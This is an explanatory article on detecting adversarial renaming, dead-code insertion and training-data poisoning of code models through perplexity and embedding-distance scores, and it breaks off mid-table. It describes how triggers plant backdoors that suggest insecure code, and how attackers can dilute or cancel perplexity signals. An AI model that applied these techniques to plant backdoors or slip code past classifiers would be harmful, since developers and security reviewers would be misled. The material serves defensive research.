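# Detecting adversarial attacks on code models by the statistical naturalness of their inputs

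## What is an adversarial attack on a code model, and what does naturalness measure?

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input. Programmers use such models to find vulnerable functions, recognise pieces of code that do the same job (clone detection), summarise a function in a sentence, or suggest a method's name from its body. Many code models start out as general models. CodeBERT, which is common in research, first learns from a large collection of code by guessing tokens, the smallest units of a program, such as names, keywords, operators and brackets. Developers then fine-tune it for one task on a smaller set of labelled examples. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 68 papers on attacks against these models and defences for them.

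### One renamed variable

Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, attacked code2vec, a model that predicts a Java method's name from its body, choosing among about 200,000 names. One of their examples is a short function that sorts a list of integers called `array` by swapping neighbours that are out of order. code2vec correctly predicted the name `sort`, with a probability of 98.54%. The researchers then renamed `array` to `mstyleids` in all nine places where it occurs and changed nothing else. The function still sorted the list, but code2vec now predicted `get`, with a probability of 99.99%. When they used `possiblematches` instead, it predicted `indexOf`.

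The altered function is an adversarial example, an input that an attacker has changed so that the victim model (the code model under attack) gives a wrong answer even though the program behaves as before. If the model $f$ gives the correct answer $y$ for the snippet $c$, the attacker looks for a behaviour-preserving change $\delta$ such that $f(\delta(c)) \neq y$. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack requires a particular one. The attack in the sorting example was targeted, because the researchers picked `get` and `indexOf` before they searched for the names.

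Yefet and colleagues hold the model's weights fixed and use gradients to find a change to the input that would push the prediction towards the wrong answer, whereas training holds the input fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. They represent a variable's name as a vector with one position for every name in the model's vocabulary, compute the gradient of the error with respect to that vector, and choose the name with the most favourable gradient. They then rename the variable throughout the function, run the model again, and repeat the step if the prediction has not changed. For code2vec, they kept the two best candidates at each step and searched two steps deep, which took a few seconds at most. The search requires access to the gradients of the victim model or a similar one.

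This search draws on code2vec's vocabulary, so `mstyleids` is a name from the model's training data, not a random string. It is odd because it appears in a sorting function.

Yefet and colleagues used two kinds of change, and most later work uses them too. Identifier renaming replaces a name the programmer chose for a variable, function or class, and can alter many tokens at once because the name recurs. Dead-code insertion adds code that never runs or has no effect on the program's result. When the researchers added the unused declaration `int upperhexdigits` to the end of the same sorting function, code2vec predicted `escape` with a probability of 100%. They point out that no algorithm can find all unreachable code in the general case, so stripping out unused variables before the model reads the code is not a complete defense.

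On methods that code2vec had named correctly, the non-targeted renaming attack changed the prediction in 94% of cases and the dead-code attack in about 78%. These figures are attack success rates, the share of attacked inputs on which the victim model is wrong. Random names changed about 66% of predictions with the same number of tries, so code2vec relies heavily on names, and an attacker needs only modest skill to exploit that. The non-targeted attack succeeded less often against other designs. It succeeded in about 42% of cases against a graph neural network that chooses the right variable for a blank in a C# program, and in about 16% against a deeper network of the same family. These figures are not directly comparable with code2vec's because the networks had at most five variables to choose from.

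A wrong method name does little harm, but the same attack matters more when the model's output determines whether somebody looks at the code. In one of the C# examples, the attack renamed a local variable to `scsqbhj`, and the model then filled a blank in a different method with the wrong field. The resulting code compiled but contained a real bug. Yefet and colleagues also imagine a developer using this attack to get malicious code past a malware classifier. They tried several defences, including one that looks for the variable name that fits worst with its neighbours.

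### Deployed models and training sets

All of these attacks exploit weaknesses that the victim model already has, without changing the model. A poisoning attack instead creates a weakness by planting altered samples in the model's training data. The attacker usually aims to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model learns from these samples. The backdoor activates when an input contains a trigger, which is a token or code pattern that the attacker put in the samples. The model performs normally on inputs without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the backdoor.

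Triggers look much like adversarial changes. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, describe an attack on code search that attaches the token `rb` to function or variable names, and another that inserts a line such as `if (rand() < 0) print("fail");`, whose condition is never true. In their threat model, the attacker can upload poisoned samples to a public site such as GitHub but does not control training. The defender has a data set that may be poisoned and a few clean samples in the same programming language, but does not know the trigger or how many samples contain it.

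*A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an attacker could realistically poison at most 5% of a training set. It notes that some experiments poisoned much more, in one case up to 20%. Results from heavily poisoned data may therefore overstate how well attacks, and perhaps defences, work, since a trigger is easier to spot when it appears in 20% of samples than when it appears in 1%.

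The survey calls attacks on a finished model "evasion attacks" and treats them separately from poisoning. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also classifies attacks partly by life-cycle stage. The stage affects how much code a detector can examine together. A detector on a deployed model must judge each snippet alone, while one on a training set can compare thousands of samples, and a trigger has to recur in many of them for the model to learn it. Adversarial names seldom recur like that. Yefet and colleagues found a few changes that worked on several snippets (adding `int introsorter = 0;` made code2vec predict `sort` for quite different methods), but a change that fooled the model on one snippet generally did not fool it on another. Once a backdoored model is in use, the attacker must also send it an input that contains the trigger, and a detector at that point again has only a single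 snippet to judge.

### Code as people write it

The idea that statistics could expose such changes goes back to work unrelated to security. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) conjectured in *On the Naturalness of Software* that although programming languages allow endless variety, the programs people actually write are mostly simple and repetitive, so a statistical language model should be able to predict them. For example, anyone who has programmed in C or Java can guess what follows `for(i=0;i<10`. In the sense that grew out of this work, naturalness is how predictable a piece of code is to a language model trained on human-written code.

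To test the conjecture, they took ten Java projects, removed the comments, and split the code into tokens. They trained a simple language model on 90% of each project's lines, measured its cross-entropy on the remaining 10%, and averaged the results over ten such splits. Cross-entropy is the average surprise per token in bits, so a lower score means more predictable text. They did the same with two collections of English text. English scored about 10 bits when the model ignored context and just under 8 when it used more context. Java's score also fell with more context, levelled off once the model used two or three preceding tokens, and dropped below 2 bits in some cases. If every distinct token had been equally likely, the Java projects would have scored between 13 and 17 bits.

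*Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) puts the gap between Java and English at 3 to 4 bits. Each bit halves the number of equally likely options, so code is 8 to 16 times more predictable than English.

Java's small, rigid grammar explains only part of why a language model can predict Java code. Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one project and tested it on nine others. All ten projects use the same grammar, so if grammar explained everything, cross-entropy should have been no higher on the other projects than on the one used for training. It was higher every time. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) later accounted for grammar and syntax in several ways and still found Java more repetitive than English. Syntax does contribute, however. *Combining Code Embedding with Static Analysis for Function-Call Completion* (2020) cites findings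 that syntax tokens make code look more predictable than it otherwise would, and that the names of variables and functions account for most of the unpredictability.

Renaming attacks change names, which are also the hardest part of clean code to predict, and this complicates detection. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017), identifiers make up almost 70% of all characters in code, and programmers coin new words far more often than authors of ordinary text do. Names that the language model has never seen are therefore common even in clean code. Code is also harder to predict when it comes from a different application area than the training code. The version of *On the Naturalness of Software* in *Communications of the ACM* reports 3 to 4.5 bits for application areas within Ubuntu when the model had trained on software from the same area, and a median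 of 5 to 5.5 bits when it had trained on the other areas. A detector can therefore find clean code unnatural because it comes from an unfamiliar area.

### Probability, cross-entropy and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to a sequence of tokens. By the chain rule, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it:

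$$p(a_1 \dots a_n) = p(a_1)\,p(a_2 \mid a_1)\,p(a_3 \mid a_1 a_2)\cdots p(a_n \mid a_1 \dots a_{n-1})$$

Long sequences always get tiny probabilities, so the product alone cannot say whether a snippet is unusual or merely long. Cross-entropy removes the effect of length. It turns each probability into a surprise in bits (a probability of 1/2 is one bit, 1/4 is two, 1/8 is three) and takes the average:

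$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(a_i \mid a_1 \dots a_{i-1})$$

Perplexity is $2^H$, and higher perplexity means less natural code. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

The line `return array.length;` has five tokens. The table gives invented probabilities for it, and for the same line after the renaming.

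| Original token | Probability | Bits | Renamed version | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 1/8 | 3 | `return` | 1/8 | 3 |
| `array` | 1/8 | 3 | `mstyleids` | 1/2,048 | 11 |
| `.` | 1/2 | 1 | `.` | 1/2 | 1 |
| `length` | 1/4 | 2 | `length` | 1/16 | 4 |
| `;` | 1/2 | 1 | `;` | 1/2 | 1 |
| Whole line | 1/1,024 | 10 | Whole line | 1/1,048,576 | 20 |

The original line has a probability of 1/1,024, a cross-entropy of 10/5 = 2 bits and a perplexity of 4. After the renaming, the probability is 1/1,048,576, the cross-entropy is 4 bits and the perplexity is 16. Most of the increase comes from the new name, but some comes from `length`, which was easier to predict after `array`. Cross-entropy is an average over tokens, so the same ten extra bits would raise it by only 0.05 bits in a 200-token function.

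Hindle and colleagues estimated these probabilities with an n-gram model, which counts token sequences in its training code. A 4-gram model assumes that only the three preceding tokens matter. To estimate how likely `length` is after `return array .`, it divides the number of times all four tokens appear in that order by the number of times the first three do. Most possible sequences never occur. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, even a model of three-token sequences has $10^{12}$ probabilities to estimate. A sequence missing from the training code would get a probability of zero, and hence infinite surprise. Smoothing prevents this by moving a little probability from sequences that appear in the training code to those that don't. The score for a rare name therefore depends much more on the smoothing rule than on observed counts.

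A neural language model replaces the counts with a network that turns the context into a list of numbers and uses them to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Similar contexts produce similar numbers, so the network can give a sensible estimate for a sequence that wasn't in its training data, and it can use a context much longer than three tokens. Some networks also split an unfamiliar name into pieces and predict it piece by piece. CodeBERT differs in that it predicts a hidden token from the code on both sides of it. Multiplying these predictions doesn't give the probability of the whole sequence, as the chain rule would, but one can still check how well CodeBERT recovers each token, and *CodeBERT-nt* (2022) uses CodeBERT instead of n-gram counts to measure naturalness.

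### What a renaming leaves alone

*A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) helps explain why an attack should show up in these numbers. They argue that code has two channels. The formal channel specifies what the computer will do, and the machine executes it unambiguously. The natural channel consists mainly of names and comments, which people read and the machine ignores. A programmer who sees a function called `quicksort` can tell what it does without stepping through it. Readers also take cues from familiar constructions. For example, `i+1` and `1+i` compute the same number, but programmers tend to settle on a few of the many equivalent ways to write something. On this account, code is predictable partly because programmers want other people to understand it.

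Renaming `array` to `mstyleids` disturbs the natural channel but leaves the formal one unchanged. Dead code is a less clear case because it adds instructions, but the program's result stays the same, and the new line often has little to do with the lines around it. An attacker who follows the victim model's gradient picks a name for its effect on that model, without regard for what people expect, so the name will often be one that no programmer would have put there. A language model trained on ordinary code has learned some of those expectations and may assign the name a low probability. *NatGen* (2022) uses the same separation to train a model. It rewrites code into unnatural forms with the same meaning, and the model learns to turn them back into something a developer would write.

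This is a reason to expect detectors to work some of the time, but attackers don't have to choose unnatural names. Casalnuovo and colleagues suggest using names and comments to guide program analysis only "in a non-adversarial setting". The natural channel is the part of the code that an attacker can rewrite without breaking the program.

Clean code can also be unnatural. *CodeBERT-nt* cites evidence that buggy lines are on average less natural than correct ones, so low naturalness may indicate a bug rather than an attack. Authorship also affects naturalness. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, paired 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that AI assistants generated from the same descriptions. In their n-gram analysis, the machine-written functions clustered together, apart from the human ones. A detector that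 uses human code as its baseline may therefore misjudge the growing share of new code that comes from AI assistants.

### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector labels an input as attacked when a score, such as perplexity, reaches a set threshold. In an example with invented counts, a detector scores 1,000 snippets, 100 attacked and 900 clean, and the scores fall into three bands.

| Perplexity | Attacked snippets | Clean snippets |
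|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 45 |
| Medium | 15 | 135 |
| Low | 5 | 720 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

If the detector flags only the high band, it catches 80 of the 100 attacked snippets, a detection rate (called recall in many papers) of 80%. It also flags 45 of the 900 clean snippets, a false alarm rate (or false positive rate) of 5%. Precision is the share of flagged snippets that are attacked, which here is 80 out of 125, or 64%. A lower threshold that also flags the medium band raises the detection rate to 95%, but it raises the false alarm rate to 20% and reduces precision to about 35%. Precision depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detector, and it would be lower if fewer than one snippet in ten were attacked.

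Many papers summarize performance across all thresholds with a single number, the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. With these counts it passes through (0, 0), (0.05, 0.80), (0.20, 0.95) and (1, 1), and the area beneath it is about 0.93. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked snippet scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. About 0.78 of the 0.93 comes from false alarm rates above 20%, at which few people would want to run a detector. A high area therefore does not guarantee a good detection rate at a tolerable number of false alarms.

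## Does an attack make a whole snippet look statistically unusual?

The simplest naturalness detector computes one perplexity score for the whole snippet and flags the snippet if the score exceeds a threshold. It needs a language model and some clean code to set the threshold, but no access to the victim model. It works only if an attack raises the snippet's score by an amount that is large compared with the differences between clean snippets' scores.

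### Which changes raise cross-entropy

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, measured how behaviour-preserving changes affect the cross-entropy of code. They were studying how far models that look for vulnerable C functions rely on irrelevant details, not building an attack detector. They wrote ten of these changes and applied each one to the test set of CodeXGLUE, a public benchmark whose vulnerability data come from the open-source projects FFmpeg and Qemu. To check that the altered functions still resembled real code, they computed cross-entropy with a 2-gram model, which predicts each token from the one before it.

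The table shows how some of the changes affect six vulnerability models. Each range runs from the least to the most affected model.

| Change | Cross-entropy | Predictions that went from correct to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rename all parameters to random tokens | Higher | About 1% or less |
| Rename the function | Similar or lower | About 1% or less |
| Remove all comments | Similar or lower | About 1% or less |
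| Reorder the parameters | Similar or lower | 2.3% to 10.6% |
| Define an extra function and call it | Similar or lower | 1.8% to 18.1% |
| Add code from the training set as a comment | Similar or lower | 2.1% to 11.5% |

Of the ten changes, only renaming the parameters raised cross-entropy, and it was among the least harmful. A detector that flagged high cross-entropy would have caught this change, which barely affected these models, and missed the three that misled them most.

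The arithmetic of the average explains much of this. If a snippet has $n$ tokens with an average surprise of $H$ bits, and somebody inserts $m$ tokens with an average of $H'$ bits, the new average is

$$H_{\text{new}} = \frac{nH + mH'}{n+m}$$

which is lower than $H$ whenever the inserted code is more predictable than the rest. For example, adding 20 tokens at 2 bits each to a 200-token function that averages 3 bits lowers the average to about 2.91. (This ignores any effect on the tokens around the insertion.) Dead code is often a stock phrase such as an unused declaration or an `if` statement, so it can easily make a snippet look more natural.

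Reordering parameters changes very few of the token pairs that a 2-gram model scores. When `(int len, char *buf)` becomes `(char *buf, int len)`, the pairs inside each declaration stay the same and only those at the edges change. Changing the function's name probably made little difference because the name usually occurs just once in the function, whereas a parameter's name recurs. A model with a longer context might pick up more of the structural changes, but Risse and Böhme used only the 2-gram model for this check.

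Their results don't show that renaming is harmless in general, because they applied the same fixed changes to every function instead of searching for the most damaging name, as an attacker would. The effect of renaming also depends on the victim model. In Yefet and colleagues' experiments, random names changed about 66% of code2vec's predictions. For attacks that insert or move code, however, the measurement gives little reason to expect a whole-snippet score to flag them.

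### What developers find unnatural

People judge structural changes differently. Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, studied models that fix bugs automatically. Other researchers had tested such models on rewritten versions of known bugs, and Le-Cong and colleagues suspected that many of the rewritten programs didn't look like code a programmer would write.

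The researchers first interviewed four senior developers, three of whom were unsure what "natural" meant for a code change. Based on the interviews, they defined a change as unnatural if it makes the code harder to read or breaks its coding conventions. They then applied 18 kinds of behaviour-preserving change to 220 real Java bugs, which gave 1,098 altered programs, and recruited ten other developers to rate them, with five judging each change.

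At least four of the five raters called the change natural in 58.4% of cases and unnatural in 19.5%. In the remaining 22% or so, the raters were more evenly split. Overall agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Developers rated as unnatural about 16% of renamings, 7% of changes to single expressions, such as turning `i++` into `i = i + 1`, and more than 60% of changes to whole statements. One of the statement changes reversed an `if` statement by negating the condition and swapping the two branches, which pushed a chain of further conditions one level deeper. Four of the five raters said it made the code harder to read. But the reversed version contains nearly the same tokens as the original, mostly next to the same neighbours, so a 2-gram model's score would change little.

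The two studies used different programming languages, and Le-Cong and colleagues rewrote loops and conditions, while Risse and Böhme mostly inserted or moved code. Even so, the studies suggest that a low cross-entropy score is poor evidence that a person would find a program's structure normal.

A detector that judged naturalness exactly as these developers did would still miss many changes that affect a repair model's output. Of the changes that made the output better or worse, 52.4% had been called natural by at least four of the five raters. Le-Cong and colleagues did not select the changes to mislead the models, whereas an attacker would.

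### How length dilutes a strange name

Even when a change raises the total surprise, a whole-snippet score averages the increase over all the tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker renames a variable that occurs four times in a 300-token snippet, and each occurrence of the new name adds 8 bits of surprise. The total rises by 32 bits, but the average rises by only about 0.11 bits per token.

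Whether a detector can use this depends on how much clean snippets differ. Suppose their cross-entropy follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, and that the attack shifts the curve without changing its shape. If an attack adds $b$ bits at each of $k$ occurrences in a snippet of $n$ tokens, the shift $\Delta$ and the area under the ROC curve are

$$\Delta = \frac{kb}{n}, \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

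where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the attacked and the clean scores both vary. For the 300-token snippet the area is about 0.56, barely better than guessing.

The next table repeats the calculation for other lengths, with everything else unchanged. The last column assumes a threshold at which the detector flags 5% of clean snippets.

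| Length in tokens | Extra bits per token | Area under the ROC curve | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 16% |
| 300 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 6% |

At 300 tokens, the detector flags 8% of attacked snippets and 5% of clean ones. The first two rows probably overstate the detector's performance, because an average over few tokens fluctuates more, so short clean snippets would differ by more than 0.5 bits. The 0.5-bit figure is also not too high for mixed code, since the application areas alone ranged from 3 to 4.5 bits in the Ubuntu measurements by Hindle and colleagues.

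A neural language model makes the dilution worse. An n-gram model's short context doesn't include an occurrence of the name ten lines earlier, so each occurrence adds roughly the full surprisal. A neural model has the earlier occurrence in its context and can predict that the name will come up again, so most of the extra surprisal comes from the first occurrence. If the first of four occurrences adds 8 bits and the other three add 1 bit each, the total increase drops from 32 bits to 11, and the area under the curve drops from 0.56 to 0.52. The increase that Risse and Böhme measured for renamed parameters might therefore have been smaller with a neural model.

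An attacker can also cancel the increase by adding a line or two of routine dead code. If the 300-token snippet originally averaged 3 bits per token and the renaming added 32 bits, 16 more tokens at 1 bit each would bring the average back to exactly 3.

### Three perplexity scores on poisoned training data

In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) tested perplexity on real files as a way to clean a training set, not to check inputs to a deployed model. They poisoned the training data of a code-completion model so that it would suggest insecure code to a chosen group of programmers. In one case, they used a licence comment ending in `license.txt` as the trigger and tried to make the model suggest `send_file` instead of a safer function. `send_file` can give outsiders access to files in arbitrary directories.

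A scanner could find poisoned files that contained the insecure call outright, so the researchers replaced `txt` in the comment with a random token and `file` in the call with a second token, derived from the first by a fixed rule. The model learns the rule from many such pairs. When it later encounters the real comment with `txt`, it applies the rule and produces `file`. The poisoned files thus contain tokens that no programmer would have put there, so a perplexity detector should be well suited to finding them.

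They tried three scores on ten attacks, using versions of CodeGen, a code-completion model, with 350 million parameters:

- The first score was the perplexity of each file under a clean model. Random tokens should raise it, so the defender removes the files with the highest perplexity.
- The second was the perplexity under a model that had already trained on the poisoned data. This model has learned the repeated parts of the poisoned files, so the defender removes the files with the lowest perplexity.
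- The third looked for a sudden jump within a file, also under the poisoned model. The fixed part of the trigger should be very easy to predict and the random token right after it very hard.

If $\text{PPL}_i$ is the perplexity of token $i$ (one divided by its probability), the third score is the largest ratio between neighbouring tokens:

$$S_1 = \max_i \frac{\text{PPL}_i}{\text{PPL}_{i-1}}$$

| Score | Poisoned files caught by removing the top-ranked 2% of the data | Data to remove in order to catch 80% of poisoned files |
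|---|---|---|
| High perplexity, clean model | 3.18% at best | At least 48% |
| Low perplexity, poisoned model | 47% to 60% in nine attacks, 19% in the tenth | 2.8% to 5.7% in nine attacks, 52% in the tenth |
| Largest jump, poisoned model | Very few | More than 50% |

Removing 2% of the data at random would catch about 2% of the poisoned files, so 3.18% is hardly an improvement. The first score did somewhat better when more data was removed. In the most favourable case, removing the highest-scoring 48% of the data caught 80% of the poisoned files, while random removal would have to discard 80% of the data to catch as many. Poisoned files in that case tended to score above average, but nearly all the highest-scoring files, which a defender would check first, were clean.

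Rubel and colleagues attribute the failure to the length of their files, which contain hundreds or thousands of tokens. Earlier work had used perplexity on short natural-language texts, in which a few random words make up a noticeable part of the sample. CodeGen's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens, so a token drawn at random has a surprisal of around 16 bits. Two such tokens in a 1,000-token file raise the average by only about 0.03 bits per token, as in the last row of the dilution table.

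The second score's much better results came mostly from detecting copies. To obtain enough poisoned files, the researchers had made many slightly different copies of a few originals (40 for most of the attacks), and the model memorised what the copies shared. The attack with the worst result in the table used fewer copies of each original. When the researchers built a poisoned set for the `send_file` attack with almost no near-duplicates, removing 2% of the data caught only 1% of the poisoned files, and catching 80% of them required removing about 72% of the data. Attacks can still work without the copies. Four of the six that the researchers repeated without near-duplicates produced insecure code in 46% to 64% of completions when the trigger was present.

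### Why the highest peak does no better than the average

The third score avoids dilution because a maximum doesn't shrink as the file grows, but it fails because clean code also has peaks. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) reports that token perplexity is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few tokens have extremely high values. Names and literals (values written directly into the code, such as numbers and strings) cause some of these spikes, as do types, separators and the way a model splits words into tokens.

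*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) gives an example of how high such a peak can be. The study compared clean snippets with versions containing small constructions that tend to confuse programmers. In one pair, the average perplexity rose from 20 to 26, but the maximum was 2,661 in both versions. Even the clean snippet therefore contained a token with a surprisal of more than 11 bits, slightly above the hypothetical value for `mstyleids` in the earlier example.

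Longer files are also more likely to contain a clean token with a peak as high as the attacker's. Suppose that one clean token in 500 has such a peak, and that these peaks occur independently. A 300-token snippet then has a 45% chance of containing at least one, and a 1,000-token file has an 86% chance. Both kinds of score therefore get worse with length, the average because the attacker's token counts for less and the maximum because more clean tokens have high peaks. The jump score has another problem. It is a ratio, so it can be large merely because the preceding token was very easy to predict, as many brackets and operators are.

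### Other whole-snippet tests

Sun and colleagues also compared the perplexity of poisoned and clean snippets, using a single-token trigger and a multi-token one. With both triggers, the poisoned snippets had slightly higher perplexity as a group, but the two groups overlapped so much that no threshold separated them well. Because perplexity was only weak evidence of whether any one snippet was poisoned, the researchers went on to combine evidence from many snippets.

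*DRAINCODE* (2026) describes an attack on code generators that look up existing code before writing their own. The attack plants triggers in the retrieved code to make the generator consume more energy. Perplexity again proved unreliable, with the false alarm rate rising sharply as the detection rate rose. The paper's explanation is that the triggers sit inside large blocks of code and leave the surrounding structure intact, so the perplexity of the whole barely changes. The model was not poisoned during training, and the defender had to judge retrieved code at the time of use, so the weakness extends beyond cleaning training sets.

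A threshold set for one language model may also not work for another. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* found that the distribution of perplexity varies substantially with the model and how it splits code into tokens. A defender who switches to a newer model would have to set the threshold again on clean code.

### Comparing a snippet with its original

Much of the difficulty is that clean snippets already vary in how predictable they are. After spending about 60 working hours and 800 US dollars on human ratings, Le-Cong and colleagues tried to replace the raters with a score based on cross-entropy. The cross-entropy of an altered program correlated strongly with that of the original, so a high score could mean either that the change was unnatural or that the original was already hard to predict.

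Their solution, Relative Naturalness Changes, measures how much the cross-entropy changed relative to the original program. They computed cross-entropy with large language models and a 4-gram model. With scores from a large language model, the metric achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.7 in separating changes the developers had rated natural from those they had rated unnatural. This figure does not directly measure how many attacks the metric would catch.

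In the dilution example, the comparison would remove the 0.5-bit variation between snippets, making the 0.11-bit increase detectable. But a detector on a deployed model normally receives only the altered snippet. It could make the comparison if the attack arrived as an edit to a file whose earlier version was on record. Ordinary edits also change the score, however, so the detector would still have to distinguish them from malicious ones.

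A detector can score a smaller piece of code without having the original. *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (2025), which deals with dead code planted in training data, proposes computing the perplexity of questionable segments. If a name adds 8 bits of surprisal and occurs once, it raises the average by less than 0.03 bits per token in a 300-token snippet, but by 0.8 bits per token in a ten-token line. However, the snippet has about thirty such lines, and any of them can cause a false alarm.

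## Can an odd variable name be found by its distance from the other names?

Scoring each variable name separately keeps the rest of the snippet from diluting the signal from an odd name. Yefet and colleagues built an early detector that does this to protect code2vec against their own renaming attack. Before a snippet reaches the deployed model, the detector measures how far each variable name is from the other names in the snippet. It doesn't use perplexity or a separate language model.

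### Names as points in space

code2vec stores a vector for every name in its vocabulary. In the code that Yefet and colleagues released, each vector is a list of 128 numbers. The model learns these numbers during training, and names that occur in similar code tend to end up with similar vectors. Each name is then a point in space, and the distance between two points is a rough measure of how little the names have to do with each other. The researchers expected an adversarial name to have little connection with the rest of the snippet, so its point should lie away from the others.

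For a snippet $c$, let $\text{Var}(c)$ be its variables and $\text{Sym}(c)$ all its identifiers and literals. The detector takes each variable $z$ in turn, averages the vectors of the other symbols, and measures the straight-line distance from that average to the vector of $z$. It then picks the variable with the greatest distance:

$$z^* = \underset{z \in \text{Var}(c)}{\operatorname{argmax}} \left\| \frac{\sum_{v \in \text{Sym}(c),\, v \neq z} \text{vec}(v)}{|\text{Sym}(c)|} - \text{vec}(z) \right\|_2$$

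If the distance for $z^*$ exceeds a threshold $\sigma$, the detector replaces that name with an "unknown" token, which code2vec also uses for names outside its vocabulary. Otherwise it passes the snippet on unchanged.

To illustrate the calculation with invented two-number vectors, suppose the sorting function contains only four symbols: `i` at (1, 0), `j` at (0, 1), `length` at (1, 1), and the name of the list. The list's original name, `array`, is at (1, 2), and the attacker's replacement, `mstyleids`, is at (4, 3). The detector includes `length` in the average but cannot flag it, because `length` is not a variable of the function.

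| Version | Variable | Average of the other symbols | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | `mstyleids` | (0.5, 0.5) | 4.3 |
| Attacked | `j` | (1.5, 1) | 1.5 |
| Attacked | `i` | (1.25, 1.25) | 1.3 |
| Original | `array` | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.6 |
| Original | `i` | (0.5, 1) | 1.1 |
| Original | `j` | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.8 |

With $\sigma = 2.7$, the value Yefet and colleagues chose, the detector replaces `mstyleids` but not `array`. The averages in the table are slightly too small because the formula leaves $z$ out of the sum but still counts it in the divisor. Dividing by three instead of four would give distances of 4.1 and 1.4, without changing the outcome. The discrepancy shrinks as the number of symbols grows.

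The replacement is a crude form of purification. It removes the misleading name without restoring `array`, so code2vec relies on the rest of the function. A false alarm removes one name from a clean function, and the model may well give the right answer without it.

This detector can flag only variables, so the brackets, types and literals that cause many of the perplexity peaks in clean code cannot set it off. It still takes a maximum over the variables, so false alarms are more likely in functions with many of them.

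### The experiment on Java methods

Yefet and colleagues tested the detector on Java-large, a collection of more than 16 million Java methods from 9,500 popular GitHub projects, with 9,000 projects for training, 200 for validation (choosing settings) and 300 for testing. They left out methods without variables or parameters, which give a renaming attack nothing to rename. Of the remaining test methods, they kept those that code2vec had named correctly. The attack then renamed one variable per method or added one unused declaration.

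The reported results measure robustness, which is 100% minus the attack success rate. In a targeted attack, a method still counts as robust if the model predicts a wrong name other than the attacker's target, so robustness looks higher for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones.

The researchers chose $\sigma$ by weighing robustness against code2vec's F1 score on clean validation methods. F1 combines precision and recall into one score out of 100. Here it measures how well code2vec names methods, not how well the detector finds attacks. They chose 2.7 because it gave about 75% robustness to untargeted renaming and reduced F1 by about 2%.

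On the test methods, robustness to untargeted renaming rose from 6.0% to 74.35%, so the attack success rate fell from 94% to about 26%. F1 on clean code fell from 100 to 97.92. These figures come from the paper's results table, but its text gives an F1 of 97.02 and a robustness of 75.35%. The table's F1 is more plausible because F1 normally lies between precision and recall, which were 98.18 and 97.75.

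The detector did even better against dead-code attacks, raising robustness to untargeted ones from about 22% to 96.73%. Yefet and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps a name that occurs only once needs a more extreme vector to change the prediction, which would also make it easier to detect.

The protection varied greatly with the label the attacker wanted. Among ten randomly chosen labels, robustness to targeted renaming rose from 10.39% to 99.98% for `mergeFrom`, but only from 55.65% to 60.27% for `load`. When the attacker inserted dead code to produce the label `load`, robustness fell slightly, from 86.65% to 85.28%. Names that push code2vec towards `load` may lie closer to ordinary names. Whatever the reason, an attacker who can choose among several useful labels would benefit from trying them all.

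### Moving the threshold

Yefet and colleagues also plotted robustness to untargeted renaming and clean F1 on the validation set for a range of thresholds. At the lowest thresholds, the detector replaces a name in almost every method, attacked or not, which makes robustness nearly perfect but lowers code2vec's performance on clean code. At the highest thresholds, the detector replaces nothing, so code2vec has the same clean F1 and the same vulnerability as it does without the detector. A defender can choose any threshold in this range without retraining code2vec.

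The detector replaces at most one variable, so robustness could hardly be near-perfect at low thresholds unless the adversarial name was almost always the farthest one. Most of the attacks that succeeded at a threshold of 2.7 therefore probably used names that were the farthest in their method but still within the threshold. Picking the farthest name is easier in a short method, which may have only one or two variables to choose from.

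The curve doesn't show the false alarm rate, and the two-point loss in F1 doesn't measure it either, because code2vec can lose a name and still predict correctly. When the researchers hid every variable name in every method, F1 fell by only about 20 points. If hiding one name hurt predictions for a flagged method as much as hiding all of them, a loss of 2.08 points would mean that the detector flagged about one clean method in ten. Hiding one name usually does less damage, so the real share could be higher, unless the flagged names are the ones code2vec relies on most.

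### The other defences in the study

The same study tried several other defences on code2vec. The table gives their clean F1 and their robustness to untargeted attacks.

| Defence | Retraining needed | Clean F1 | Robustness to renaming | Robustness to dead code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 100 | 6.0% | 22.83% |
| Distance detector | No | 97.92 | 74.35% | 96.73% |
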